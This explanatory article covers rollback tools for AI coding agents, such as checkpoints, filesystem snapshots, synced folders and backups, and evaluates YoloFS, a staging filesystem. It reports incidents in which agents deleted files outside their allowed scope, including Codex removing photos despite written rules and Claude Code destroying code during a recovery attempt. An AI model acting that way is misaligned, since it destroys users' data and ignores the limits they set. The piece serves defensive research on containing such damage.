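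Copilot CLI's rewind, by contrast, restores the entire workspace, including files that shell commands changed. It requires a Git repository with at least one commit. GitHub warns that rewinding also reverts the user's own edits and deletes every new file, whether or not Git tracks it. Suppose Alice gives Copilot a task at 2 p.m. and saves a page of notes in the project folder at 3. If she rewinds to the 2 p.m. prompt, she loses her notes and cannot undo the rewind.

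Codex had no built-in undo in April 2026, according to *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* (2026). An experimental `/undo` command had existed briefly, but it caused more problems than it solved and OpenAI removed it, so users had to rely on Git.

Several other harnesses use what *Safe to Resume?* (2026) calls a shadow Git repository, which records versions of the project without touching the project's own history. If the user has turned the feature on, the agent Hermes saves a version there before it changes files or runs a command that it recognises as destructive. It may not recognise a command such as `make clean`. OpenDev, the harness described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), avoids this problem by saving a version at every step that modifies files. It also logs the last 50 operations of its built-in tools for quick undo. OpenDev saves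 versions with `git add .`, which normally skips ignored files, so it probably can't restore a lost `.env`.

Checkpoint systems can also fail or cause damage. Cline's checkpoint system temporarily renamed the project's `.git` folder while it worked, and an interruption could leave the project without its history. In another report, a damaged shadow repository disabled Cline's restore function in every project. A Cursor agent deleted a user's project and then crashed, which destroyed the checkpoints needed to recover the files.

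### Filesystem snapshots and virtual machines

A filesystem is the part of the operating system that organises files on a disk. Some filesystems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, can take a snapshot that preserves the contents of a disk or folder as they were at one moment. A snapshot includes the `.git` folder and files that Git ignores, and deleting a ZFS snapshot normally requires administrator rights. In one report, Gemini CLI deleted a backup copy of a project's Git history during a clean-up, and only a ZFS snapshot saved the commits.

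Zhong and colleagues point out two drawbacks of filesystem snapshots. Restoring an entire filesystem may discard unrelated work that the user did after the snapshot, although copying single files out of the snapshot avoids this. The disk also has to use a format that supports snapshots, so most people would need to move their existing data first.

Agents change more than files. *Returning to Development States* (2026) also lists installed packages, databases and running services, and notes that a Git-level checkpoint keeps only files under version control. A snapshot of a whole virtual machine can preserve the rest. The hosting service E2B, for example, saves a sandbox's disk and memory, including running programs, when a developer requests it. This helps if the agent works inside the virtual machine, but it can't undo changes made by an agent running directly on Alice's Mac.

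### Synced folders and backups

Services such as Dropbox and iCloud copy changes, including deletions and file damage, from one computer to a server and the user's other devices. A synced folder therefore works as a backup only because the service also keeps deleted files and older versions, usually for a limited time.

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that in November 2026 Claude deleted the current syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox.

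Syncing can also cause data loss. To save space, iCloud can keep a document's contents on its server and leave only a placeholder on the Mac. In one reported case, Claude Cowork copied such placeholders to a new location and then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents. The copies had the right names but contained zero bytes, so checking the file names would not have revealed the loss.

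The safest copy is one that the agent cannot reach, such as a disconnected drive or a backup account whose password is not on the computer. One Codex user recovered a 2,200-line program from such a copy after the agent judged it unnecessary and deleted it. A drive that stays connected is less safe. In another report, Codex spent two days deleting personal photos from a second drive, `D:`, despite written rules that limited deletions to the project. A backup that keeps only the latest state of each folder could have lost those photos too, so backups need to keep older versions.

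Suppose an agent in full-access mode deletes Alice's home directory at 3 p.m., including her project:

| Copy | What Alice gets back |
|---|---|
| Git history inside the project | Nothing, because the agent deleted it too |
| Claude Code checkpoints | Nothing, because a shell command did the damage |
| Commits she pushed to GitHub at noon | The project as it was at noon, without ignored files |
| Filesystem snapshot from 2:30 p.m. | Everything as it was at 2:30 |
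| Synced documents folder | The documents, if the service still has them |
| Disconnected drive, last updated the night before | Everything except the day's work |

Without staging, snapshots, version control or backups, a user would depend on file-recovery software. Such software failed after the home-directory deletion of December 2025. Docker writes that by the time anyone tried to recover the files, the freed parts of the disk contained only zeros.

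Asking the agent to repair the damage can make things worse. After Claude Code deleted the 76 unpushed commits, it discarded all the code while attempting a recovery. In another session, it deleted a user's uncommitted files, restored outdated versions as if they were the lost ones, and then deleted everything again. It is safer to stop the agent and copy whatever is left before anyone tries a repair.

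### How YoloFS holds changes back

All these tools let the agent change the real files and try to restore them later. Staging keeps the agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. Caper, the reviewer that first runs a command in an isolated copy of the project, is similar but leaves the decision to a model.

YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues built, leaves it to the user. It is a filesystem layer between the agent's commands and the disk, and it covers the whole disk, not only the project:

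1. **The agent runs a command.** YoloFS writes new and changed content to a separate store. If the command deletes a file, YoloFS hides the file from the agent and leaves the real one in place.
2. **YoloFS asks about sensitive paths.** If a command tries to open a file that the user has not yet allowed or refused, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the path, the operation and the program. By default, this applies to the user's home directory. The user can answer once or set a rule for the future, and YoloFS refuses access if no answer comes.
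3. **YoloFS takes a snapshot after the command.** It also gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
4. **The agent can return to an earlier snapshot.** YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can go back to them if returning was a mistake.
5. **The user reviews the result.** They can commit the changes to the real disk, discard them, or leave them for later. YoloFS rejects any attempt by the agent to commit.

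Like a sandbox, YoloFS applies a rule about a path to every command, however the agent writes it.

In one of the researchers' test projects, the agent has to build a package from a 41-line project with `make package`. The Makefile calls a chain of scripts, one of which deletes the source code. Claude Code ran the command, and YoloFS reported that `src/`, `README.md` and `LICENSE` were gone, although the real files never changed. Claude immediately returned to the previous snapshot, which still had the files, and then read through the scripts to find the cause.

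Without YoloFS, Claude Code ran the same command and lost the source code. Copilot read the packaging scripts first, recognised the danger and asked the user. Codex could not finish the job in its sandbox and asked to run the command outside it. If the user had agreed, the command would have deleted the files.

### What the tests of YoloFS found

The packaging task was one of 11 in which a routine command did hidden damage. With YoloFS, Claude Code corrected the damage in eight. Without it, Claude Code failed in ten and asked the user in the other. Nobody had told it to look for destructive changes, so the list of changed files was apparently enough to prompt most of the corrections. With only 11 tasks, the true success rate with YoloFS on tasks like these could plausibly range from about 39% to 94%.

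In the other three tasks, Claude saw the changes but accepted them:

- A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. Claude noticed this and took it for normal deployment behaviour.
- An installation script overwrote the project's settings and its `.env` file with standard values, which Claude considered safe.
- A program for repairing settings reset two files, and Claude took the changes for the repairs it had asked for.

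The deployment script was short and readable, and Claude corrected its errors in two of the three tasks that used programs without source code. Its remaining errors therefore came less from hidden commands than from misjudging what the user wanted. YoloFS still held back the changes, so a user could have rejected them, but the experiment didn't test whether a user would.

The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each with a single file operation such as copying or deleting:

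| Harness | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved interactions for Claude Code without making it less successful, because it never prompted the user about files inside the project. Codex did equally well by relying on its sandbox. The comparison used an early-2026 version of Claude Code that prompted the user about most shell commands. The automatic reviewer that is now the default also removes most of those prompts, so YoloFS would probably save a current user fewer of them. Its main advantage would be the ability to undo changes.

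Zhong and colleagues kept the hidden-damage projects small, at 10 to 41 lines of code, so that the agents could inspect them easily. This also helped the harnesses without YoloFS. But three missing items are much harder to spot among thousands of files from a real build.

YoloFS runs only on Linux, so it would not have protected the Mac and Windows users whose losses drew the most attention. In a test with the Linux kernel source code, it was about as fast as the ordinary filesystem, except that committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

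### Leaked secrets and other machines

No undo tool can reverse the leak of a secret. If a malicious build script sends Alice's SSH key to an attacker, the attacker still has the key after she restores her files. She can prevent further use by replacing the key on every machine that accepts it, but the attacker keeps anything already copied. This is why YoloFS prompts the user before a program reads a sensitive file.

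YoloFS holds back only changes to local files, so an agent working under it could still delete a cloud database or send an email, and those actions would take effect at once. If an agent changes the structure of a remote database and then rolls the local files back to an earlier snapshot, the project's code no longer matches the database.

*Planarian* (2026) presents a research system that saves local files and remote data together. In its example, an agent installs packages, then creates a file and updates a database. Restoring the state saved after the installation removes the file and reverses the database update but keeps the packages. This works only if the remote system can return to an earlier state, so it cannot undo a payment or a sent email.

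*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with long-term memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that only correct the agent's own stored notes. Even fewer could reverse an effect on the outside world. Users still depend on network limits, approval prompts and backups of the remote data for such actions.

### Whether users will read the list of changes

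Staging replaces many small approval decisions with one larger review per task. A developer who gives an agent six tasks a day would do six reviews instead of answering perhaps 300 prompts. The review also comes after the commands have run, so the user can see which files a command such as `make package` deleted instead of having to guess beforehand.

People may pay more attention to a few larger decisions, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. But a plan is short and written for people, and a list of changed files may be neither. The list from the Linux kernel test had 100,000 entries, and nobody would read them all.

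The user also has to catch the mistakes that are hardest to spot. If the agent corrects the obvious damage itself, the harmful changes left in the list are those that looked reasonable to the agent, as in the three tasks that Claude got wrong. A user might notice at a glance that `src/` is missing, but they would have to open `.env` or compare it with the old version to notice that its settings are wrong.

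The YoloFS experiments don't show whether users would catch a harmful change in a long list, because a program answered the prompts and no person reviewed the changes. A direct test would plant a harmful change in lists of different lengths and count how often users reject it, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. Until then, a list that puts deletions and changes outside the project first, and groups build output into one line, would give a tired user a better chance of noticing a harmful change.
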